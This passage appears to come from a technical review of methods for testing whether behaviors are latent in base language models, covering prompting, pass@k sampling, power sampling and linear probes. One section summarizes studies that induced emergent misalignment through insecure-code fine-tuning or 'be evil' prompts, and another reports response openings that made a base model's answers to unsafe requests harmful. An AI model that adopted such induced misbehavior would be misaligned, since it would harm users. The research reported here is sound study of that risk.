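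Scores leveled off after 10 to 30 examples, and choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them. Zhao and colleagues raised the first-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61 by trying 100 candidates for a fourth example. Two more examples chosen in a similar way brought it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the official model. They also used the same examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With Mistral, prompting and SFT did about equally well on the first turn until there were more than 50 examples, when SFT pulled ahead. SFT on one-turn examples also improved the model's second-turn answers, while putting those examples in the prompt made them worse.

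### Prompts for misaligned behavior

Fine-tuning an assistant on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some have tried to reproduce it with prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned four released assistants on insecure code and compared them with the same assistants under two prompts. One prompt told the model to be evil, and the other gave eight examples of evil answers. On a scale from 0 to 100 for evilness, answers averaged 28 from the fine-tuned models, 50 with the instruction, and 17 with the examples.

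Either prompt could therefore make the models misbehave, but only the fine-tuned models consistently behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a related difference in activations. Fine-tuning moved the activations for all inputs in nearly the same direction, whereas the changes produced by examples in a prompt depended more on the input. Matching average scores are therefore weak evidence that a prompt and a fine-tuning run rely on the same mechanism in the model.

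In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) took their prompts from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning or left-leaning answers to economics questions. They also prompted the original GPT-4.1 with five of these questions and their answers, repeating this with five random selections. The prompt produced most of fine-tuning's political shift on new economics questions, but much less of it on other subjects, such as criminal justice. The same method failed to reproduce the emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

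This result doesn't establish that fine-tuning created the wider shift. The prompt contained only five examples, while fine-tuning went through 200 examples four times, and GPT-4.1 has had safety training that a short prompt may not overcome. Afonin and colleagues (2026), whom Li and colleagues cite, report that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment.

### A prompt can teach as well as reveal

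Suppose a researcher invents a cipher, shows a base model several encoded words with their solutions, and finds that the model can decode a new one. The cipher didn't exist during pretraining, so the model must have learned it from the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) calls this task learning and distinguishes it from task recognition, in which the examples only indicate which familiar task to perform. For example, a few film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" are enough for a model to recognize sentiment classification. Pan and colleagues found that small models can already recognize tasks and larger ones are not much better at it, while task learning improves considerably with model size and the number of examples. So the larger the base model, the less a successful few-shot prompt reveals about what the model could already do.

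Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe recognition mathematically. An ideal predictor trained on many tasks treats the prompt as evidence about which task it faces:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) · P(prompt | task)

Suppose the target task starts out a million times less likely than the alternatives, and each example is ten times more probable under the target task than under the others. After six examples the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 for the target. A few examples can therefore bring out a behavior that would almost never appear unprompted, without teaching the model anything.

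According to this theory, if pretraining included the task, some sufficiently long prompt will get nearly ideal performance on it. If the task requires behavior unlike anything in pretraining, an ideal predictor may need its weights changed. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model. A model trained on coins with biases from across the whole range can predict a coin whose exact bias was not in its training data, and a model trained on enough puzzles may handle a new cipher similarly.

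A prompt that researchers optimize by computer is more likely than a handwritten one to add an ability the model lacked, so its success doesn't show that the ability was already there. A soft prompt, for example, replaces words with vectors that can be adjusted freely. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts can make even an untrained network predict coin flips well, and *Novel-WD* (2024) reports that a short trained prefix can store one to three new facts. One check is to repeat the optimization on a copy of the model with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2, and the random copy did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

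### Controls that separate the two

One control is to replace the correct labels in a few-shot prompt with random ones. When Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks dropped only slightly. The models can't have learned the correct labeling from random labels, so that ability must have come from pretraining.

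Zhao and colleagues scrambled URIAL's examples too. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with the correct ones. It scored 6.83 when the prompt contained the answers without their questions, so nearly all the benefit came from seeing what a good answer looks like. But when they paired each question with the answer to another, the score fell to 5.69, lower than with no examples. The model had apparently learned from the prompt that answers needn't fit their questions. So a drop after scrambling doesn't prove that the model was learning the skill from the original examples, since it may be learning something harmful from the scrambled ones.

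A prompt can also show the right style without showing the target skill. If the examples contain only polite, well-organized answers about renewable energy and the model then solves equations, it didn't learn algebra from the examples. When Lin and colleagues added five examples to URIAL, including one on mathematics and one on coding, the average helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter models fell slightly. That would be surprising if the examples worked by teaching skills.

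Prompting with only a description of the behavior, without examples, is a stricter test because the model has to supply every instance itself, provided the description doesn't spell out a method. Such a prompt can also produce the behavior more often than fine-tuning does. Graham and colleagues tested prompts on another group's data for training a model to claim consciousness. Their few-shot prompt produced the measured behaviors at an average rate of 27 percent, close to the fine-tuned model's 32 percent, while an instruction to adopt the persona produced them at 82 percent. The higher rate shows that the model can adopt the persona when instructed, but a rate closer to the fine-tuned model's would have been better evidence about the fine-tuning.

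A shorter prompt can teach the model less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 4.62 with only the renewable-energy example, close to its 4.74 with all three. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues used a two-token opening to bring a base model up to the level of its RL-trained version. They chose the opening from 20 candidates by how well the model's answers agreed with one another, without looking at the correct answers. Choosing one of 20 options conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, far too little to teach the model to solve mathematics problems.

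Researchers can also test situations that the examples don't cover, such as refusals, which were missing from the fourteen conversations. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) proposes a graded version of this test that keeps a robot's objects and movements the same while changing the lesson. The example may require a familiar routine, a new combination of familiar constraints, or a rule from a family that training excluded. A similar series for language models could help distinguish a behavior that only needs a suitable prompt from one whose components the model has never combined.

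Finally, an arbitrary task can show how much the model learns from a prompt. Gröger and colleagues included a letter cipher and a lookup table in their fine-tuning experiments because nothing in pretraining determines the answers. The same idea would work for prompts. If eight examples are enough to teach a base model an arbitrary cipher, then eight examples of the target behavior might have taught the model that behavior too.

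### Why a failed prompt is weak evidence of absence

Small changes in formatting can make a model look capable or incapable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task varied by up to 76 percentage points with the format of a few-shot prompt. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points but the median was only 6.4, so the extreme cases are not typical. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of about 30 points from changing only the separator between examples.

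The same is true of behaviors other than accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave the base model Olmo-3-7B unsafe requests and supplied the start of its response. Of the responses that began with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4 percent were harmful, compared with 0.2 percent of those that began with a period, a blank line and then "Okay". A researcher who tried only one of these openings would misjudge how the model tends to behave.

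Some prompts that suit a fine-tuned model are unsuitable for its base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which examines why models agree with users' mistakes, had to change its test for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The original prompts included a user's statement beginning "I believe the answer is", but a base model has no chat format and no settled convention about who "I" is. The revised prompts stated the wrong answer as fact. Without that change, a negative result might have meant only that the base model did not process the prompt as a conversation.

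A prompt that works may not look sensible. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a set of midtraining data and retrained Olmo-3-7B on it. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17 percent accuracy on mathematics problems, about the same as "Think step by step" at 15 percent, but someone unaware of the edit would have no reason to try the duck prompt.

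Researchers also cannot try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any text prompt of manageable length makes a given transformer perform a given task is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and many useful prompts are easy to find. But unless P = NP, no efficient general procedure can certify that no prompt works.

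Even a complete search over prompts could miss something the model has learned. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. Although the training had included both coins, no prompt could make the networks expect exactly these two, because evidence for one is evidence against the other, but changing the weights could.

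### Reporting a failed search

A failed search for a prompt that reproduces the behavior is more convincing if readers can see how thoroughly the researchers searched. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the sampling settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. Researchers should also separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. In 140,000 responses from four instruction-tuned models, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that unreadable answers accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between formats.

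The arithmetic for failed samples also applies to failed prompts. If researchers draw 100 prompts at random from a stated source and none works, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3 percent of the prompts from that source would work, but they can't draw any conclusion about prompts from other sources.

A failed search is also more informative when the same method has succeeded on other models. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tested, but their method had found one for both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. The Llama result is consistent with earlier reports that Llama models gain little from RL. When a search does find a working prompt, researchers need to confirm it on new questions. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's performance carries over reliably only if the number of questions used to choose it roughly exceeds the prompt's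 length in tokens.

When a search for a prompt fails, a small amount of fine-tuning can serve as a second test. Kane and colleagues used their limited-parameter method on Gemma-3-27B, a released assistant known to express distress in some circumstances. Updating 5 percent of the adapter's parameters produced distress about as strongly as updating all of them. Two control behaviors, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25 percent. But Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, so the method seems to measure how readily a model adopts a behavior. A model that doesn't show a behavior after a small fine-tune may still be capable of it.

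## Sampling the base model many times

Researchers can also let a base model attempt the same task hundreds of times and check whether any attempt succeeds. This counts successes however the base model words them, including those that scoring the fine-tuned model's outputs would miss. But every attempt has to be checked, so most studies use mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with a set of tests to pass.

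### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers average it over all the problems in a benchmark and plot it against k. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and rises.

In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n samples for each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

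pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The ratio is the share of groups of k that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 128 samples are correct, the estimate of pass@16 is 1 − (112 × 111)/(128 × 127), or 23.5 percent. Putting the observed rate, 2/128, into the first formula gives 22.3 percent. That method gives estimates that are too low on average, while the formula with combinations is unbiased.

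When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. This makes the right-hand end of a pass@k curve noisy. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, a set of 128 samples includes a correct one only 63 percent of the time.

If the success rate is one in 1,000, pass@1024 is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64 percent, so a set of 1,024 samples contains no success more than a third of the time. If a researcher draws 1,024 samples and none succeeds, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/1024), or about 0.3 percent. The table gives the same two figures for other numbers of samples.

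| Samples | Chance of at least one success if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound on the rate after no successes (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| 128 | 12% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 0.3% |

### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues used pass@k on far more problems than the two in their perplexity analysis. For mathematics, they compared four base models (LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5) with models that other groups had trained from them using RL that rewarded only correct final answers. They used six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME, and drew 128 to 1,024 samples per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long. The base models received no worked examples, so they could not pick up a solution method from the prompt.

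The RL models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started up to 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME but eventually fell behind too. Yue and colleagues listed which AIME problems each model could solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that its RL version solved.

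Yue and colleagues found similar curves for programming and for mathematics problems with images. The starting models in those experiments had already been instruction-tuned, so the results concern RL after earlier post-training. They concluded that current RL methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways to reason.

The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the long solutions of the reasoning model R1, stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along the whole pass@k curve, while an RL-trained version of the same base model did not. The two training sets differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But it does show that base models don't always catch up at large k, and that pass@k can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

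The crossing was less clear when Yue and colleagues trained six models themselves from Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different RL algorithm. On 821 held-out competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1 percent, and the trained models' ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. A clear gap appeared with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent.

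### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95 percent of the time and the second 0.01 percent of the time. Its average accuracy has risen from 25.5 to 47.5 percent, but its average pass@1024 has fallen from nearly 100 to 55 percent. The two models' pass@k curves cross because training made the model worse at the second problem.

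*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how this can happen even though training never rewards a wrong answer. RL usually draws a small group of responses to each problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and each group has 8 responses, 92 percent of groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's outputs less varied and shifts probability toward the approach it already favors, which on this problem is wrong.

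*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that once at least one sample for a problem is correct, further updates on that problem can't add to the set of problems the model can solve, but they continue to narrow its outputs.

A crossing therefore shows that training reduced the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts, but it doesn't show whether the trained model's abilities were latent. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise treats a crossing as a sign of how training moves probability among problems, not as evidence of an absolute limit on what the base model can do. To test for latency, researchers need to look at which problems the fine-tuned model solves. The base model might solve all of them in enough attempts even if its curve stays lower throughout, or it might lead overall and still fail on a few of them. The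 finding that Qwen2.5-7B solved all 19 AIME problems that its RL version solved is better evidence of latency than the crossing.

Yue and colleagues tested whether changing how they sampled the RL model could restore its lost variety. They raised its temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its token choices were about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but remained below the base model's, so more confident token choices don't fully explain the narrowing.

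### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts per problem it would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average. Language models don't guess uniformly, but with many attempts, a few lucky answers can make a model look much more capable than it is. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 8,192 attempts per problem, solved every problem in a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them.

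Yue and colleagues took two precautions against counting lucky guesses as successes. They removed the AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally got right when it answered without reasoning, which left 18, and the curves still looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the RL model. These small samples provide no evidence that the base model depended more on luck than the RL model did.

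Readers can disagree about what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution that they classify as correct. The question asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the response sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the response ends with the right answer, 73. A strict reader would reject this solution for its arithmetic, while a lenient one would accept it because the method is valid.

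Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated the reading in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts a sample as correct only if its final answer is right and another language model approves its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The estimator is the same as before, except that c is now the number of samples that meet both conditions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and found that the RL model scored higher on this measure at every k up to 1,024. They argue that the base model catches up on ordinary pass@k largely because its faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

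They also explain why rewarding final answers could improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 percent of the time. Responses with sound reasoning will then receive above-average rewards, so RL makes them more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. This argument holds only if the model already produces some sound reasoning, so it is compatible with that reasoning having been latent.

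CoT-Pass@k depends on the accuracy of its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested judges by editing 720 correct solutions. The model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge accepted 90 percent of the original solutions, 92 percent after the researchers changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, and 71 percent after they changed only the final answer. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong answers but also overlooked the changed numbers. One of them, Qwen3.6, accepted 34 percent of the solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. It accepted 54 percent when the same wrong number also replaced the right one throughout the reasoning, apparently because the reasoning and the answer now agreed.

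With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. CoT-Pass@k therefore adds little to pass@k for newer models. It still matters for Qwen2.5, the family Wen and colleagues studied, but the audit leaves it unclear whether the judge rejected so many of those solutions because their reasoning was faulty or only because it looked untidy. The edits were also mild, and a lenient grader might accept a solution with one wrong number, such as the one about the 900 residents.

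Dragoi and colleagues avoid judges by requiring a model to succeed more often. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

Pass@1 weights every threshold equally. Pass@1024 puts about 95 percent of the weight on thresholds below 0.3 percent, so it hardly distinguishes a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time from one that it always solves. On five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9 percent of the problems at least a fifth of the time, and after a standard form of RL this share was 22.7 percent. The share solved at least four fifths of the time rose from 1.1 to 12.0 percent.

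A high threshold removes lucky guesses, but it also removes the rare successes that a test for latent behavior is meant to find. Elicitation makes an unreliable behavior reliable, so one would expect a large gain at τ = 0.8 whether the behavior was latent or new. A threshold slightly above the success rate of random guessing would be more useful, which is a little over 3.3 percent with 30 equally likely answers.

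### Token limits and temperature

Some responses fail because they reach the token limit before giving an answer. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models on the 2026 AIME with long reasoning. At a limit of about 16,000 tokens, 84 to 90 percent of the responses were cut off. Raising the limit to about 65,000 tokens increased pass@64 from 40.0 to 96.7 percent. More samples can't make up for a limit that is too low, because if every successful response is longer than the limit, the measured success rate is zero at any k. The limit can also bias a comparison between models if one writes much longer responses than the other.

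Temperature and the rule for discarding unlikely tokens matter too. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so at each step the sampler kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 1 percent, and a single rival token has the other 99 percent. A temperature of 0.6 raises the odds to the power 1/0.6, which reduces the token's probability to about 0.05 percent. The top-p rule then removes the token because the rival alone makes up more than 95 percent. No number of samples would include this solution, even though sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p would produce the token about once in 100 attempts.

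Yue and colleagues found that raising the temperature above 1.0 made the base model's text less coherent and lowered its performance, while the RL model's performance stayed fairly stable. They chose 0.6 because both models did well there. This makes the comparison fair, but 0.6 is not necessarily the best temperature for finding the rarest behaviors.

### Tasks with many steps

Some of the evidence that RL can add abilities comes from agents that use tools over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. T matters because some questions need one lookup before another. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director's name. If it can search only once, repeating the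 attempt won't help unless it already knows part of the answer.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, producing one version with RL and another with SFT on expert demonstrations, both from the same 200 training questions. It then tested the starting model and both trained versions on 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt. On a single attempt, the starting model was slightly ahead of the RL version, 36.3 to 33.5 percent. The order reversed at around four attempts, and after 64 attempts the RL version had solved 81 questions, the starting model 77 and the SFT version 73. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with RL ahead when there were few attempts and behind when there were many.

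The RL version leads 81 to 77 because it solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. If each of these six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that neither form of training targeted, the RL version gained three and lost three, so some turnover is normal. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL version solved nine questions that the SFT version missed and missed one that the SFT version solved, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2 percent of the time.

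Zhai and colleagues describe the gained questions as ones the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. But 64 failed attempts at a question show only that the model's success rate on it was probably below 4.6 percent. Their own analysis of how the model changed also points to amplification, since they conclude that RL shifted probability toward search strategies the starting model already used and did not add many new ones. The RL version tried about 46 different sequences of searches per question, the starting model about 40, and the SFT version only about 15. On this account, RL made rare successes more common, and the gains count as newly created abilities only if the starting model is limited to 64 attempts.

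*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports larger gains with fewer samples. The researchers trained search agents from GLM 4.5 Air, a released model that could already do search tasks. Some of the tasks give partial credit, so they measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of RL on writing biomedical reports, the trained model's average max@1 matched the starting model's max@8, and its max@2 exceeded the starting model's max@16. In a separate experiment, they looked at questions left out of training that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. After one round of RL, the model solved 37.2 percent of these at least once in 16 attempts. They interpret both results as evidence that RL did more than sharpen existing behavior.

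Sixteen attempts are too few to establish this. A model that solves a question 3 percent of the time will fail it 16 times in a row 61 percent of the time, and a fresh set of 16 attempts will then include a success 39 percent of the time without any training. Some of the 37.2 percent probably reflects this luck, and resampling the starting model would show how much. The max@k result doesn't have this problem, but it stops at k = 16, while many of the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments crossed only after tens or hundreds of samples. *KARL* and Zhai and colleagues give reasons to expect agent tasks to differ from single-answer mathematics, but showing that the abilities were out of reach before training would take many more attempts by the starting models.

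### Facts that 128 samples missed

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a behavior can be latent even when it doesn't appear in many samples. The researchers used RL to train three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions, such as those people type into a search engine, without looking anything up or reasoning first. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so a model that answered more test questions correctly after training must have already known the facts, apart from any it guessed.

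Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2 to 46.4 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 21.4 to 34.1 percent. One or two samples from a trained model were often as good as 16 or 32 from the same model before training. At 256 samples, the gap had narrowed considerably, as one would expect if training mostly made rare correct answers common.

Yang and colleagues then looked at questions for which 128 samples from the original model contained no correct answer. After RL, the models' first choice was correct for 6 to 13 percent of these questions. Some of these correct answers may have been guesses, since short factual answers such as countries and years are easier to guess than long solutions. But training could not have taught these facts, so the lack of a correct answer in 128 samples didn't mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

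Questions that the models never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18 percent of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83 percent of the full improvement. Over many rounds of training, the models occasionally answered one of these questions correctly, and RL reinforced the correct answer. But RL brought almost no improvement on SimpleQA, a much harder benchmark on which the original models scored only 4 to 5 percent.

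### Better single answers without training

Pass@k gives a model credit for a correct answer even if picking it out from the wrong ones would require a checker. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether a base model could match an RL-trained one with a single answer and no checker. They reasoned that if RL mainly makes a model's likely responses more likely, a sampler should be able to do this directly.

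Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each whole response with a probability proportional to p₀(y|x)^α, where p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of response y to prompt x and α is 4 in their main experiments. It reweights responses by the base model's own probability instead of the reward used in the reweighting formula for RL, so it adds no information about which answers are right.

Lowering the temperature gives different results from power sampling because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, rather than over whole responses. Suppose a first token with probability 0.4 always leads to the same response, while another with probability 0.6 leads to three different responses, each with a total probability of 0.2. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the token probabilities, which favors the second token, 0.36 to 0.16. Power sampling squares the probabilities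 of whole responses, which favors the first token, 0.16 to 0.12 (3 × 0.2²). Power sampling therefore tends to avoid tokens that have a high probability but lead to many unlikely continuations.

Calculating these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them. The sampler generates a block of text, picks a random point in what it has generated so far, and rewrites everything from there. It accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions, with a correction for how likely the sampler was to propose each. After ten of these steps, it moves on to the next block. On MATH500, the method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

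Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, compared with 78.5 percent after RL on similar problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3 percent and the RL model scored 53.7 percent. Power sampling also kept its outputs varied, and its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than the RL model's for every k greater than 1.

These results are better evidence of latency than success at a large k, since the method can't use a checker to pick out lucky answers. Lowering the temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0 percent on MATH500, achieving about two thirds of the improvement from RL, so a comparison that sampled the base model only at its default temperature would exaggerate what RL had added. However, a sampler that favors probable text will also favor memorized solutions, and Qwen's developers haven't disclosed its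 training data.

### Behaviors without an automatic checker

Character traits, such as warmth or a tendency to flatter, are harder to test by repeated sampling. There is no answer key, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge each response, and the chance of at least one false detection rises as k grows. If the judge wrongly detects the trait in 1 percent of responses that lack it, there is a 92 percent chance that it will detect the trait at least once in 256 such responses. Having people read every response the judge accepts would help, but it is slow.

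A trait is a tendency that appears across many situations, so even with a perfect judge, one kind reply in 1,000 doesn't show that the model has a kind character, whereas one correct mathematical proof is enough to show that the model can produce it. For traits, it makes more sense to measure how often the behavior occurs and whether it occurs across different prompts, which is closer to Cover@τ than to pass@k.

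Karan and Du's method also avoids the problem, because it produces one response to judge instead of hundreds. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each response to 805 everyday requests with GPT-4-turbo's. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 8.59, compared with 7.62 after RL on mathematics. The gains are small, and the RL had not targeted this kind of request, so the test provides little evidence about training meant to shape an assistant's manner.

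### What success and failure at a given k rule out

If a base model succeeds within k samples, and not by a lucky guess, it didn't need fine-tuning to produce the behavior within that many samples. Fine-tuning may still have taught the model something, such as a more reliable method for solving the same problem. The base model may also have memorized the answer if its pretraining data included the question.

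If all k samples fail, the result rules out success rates above the bound in the table, but only for the prompt, temperature and token limit that the researchers used. The bound also applies only to a single problem chosen before sampling. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 problems, and a model has about a 0.3 percent chance of solving each one on any given attempt. After 1,024 attempts at each problem, about five will have no successes. A researcher who calls those five unreachable has selected them partly for bad luck, and needs to sample the base model on them again.

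Finally, a failure doesn't show which part of a task the base model can't do. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, 1,024 complete attempts would almost certainly all fail, even though the model can sometimes perform each step.

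## Probes and steering vectors taken from the base model

The tests so far judge a base model by the text it writes or the probabilities it gives to text. But a model can also compute information that never appears in its output, and fine-tuning may later put that information to use. Researchers look for it in the model's activations. For each token, a transformer passes a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running sum, called the residual stream, has 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers read it with linear probes and change it with steering vectors.

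### Applying a base model's probe to its successors

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w contains one weight for each entry in x, and b is a constant. To fit a probe for harmful requests, researchers run safe and unsafe prompts through the base model and record x at one layer for each prompt. They choose w and b so that, as far as possible, unsafe prompts score above zero and safe ones score below. They then test the probe on prompts they didn't use to fit it.

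Next they run the same prompts through the fine-tuned model and apply the base model's w and b unchanged. A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model would be less informative because it might rely on a representation that fine-tuning created. If the original probe still works, the fine-tuned model represents the information in roughly the same way as the base model. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that probes often, but not always, transfer from base models to instruction-tuned ones.

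Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, extended the test to distilled models. The experiment used four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each had two fine-tuned versions, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and tested each probe only on kinds of prompts missing from its training data.

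Tsatsos measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 when Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned models. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

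The representation still changed. Tsatsos took the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, and measured the angle between this direction in each base model and in its successors. The angle was 31 to 35 degrees after distillation and 17 to 34 degrees after instruction tuning. If rotation were the only thing affecting the probe, a rotation of θ would preserve a fraction cos θ of the probe's separation between the two groups, which is 87 percent for 30 degrees.

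A loss of that size would hardly show in the AUC. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centers d standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 means that d is 1.81. Multiplying d by 0.87 gives 1.57, which lowers the AUC only to 0.87. The model can therefore change noticeably inside while the AUC stays nearly the same. The transferred probes did a little better than expected from the angles, keeping 88 to 98 percent of the separation that freshly trained probes achieved in the distilled models. This may be because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

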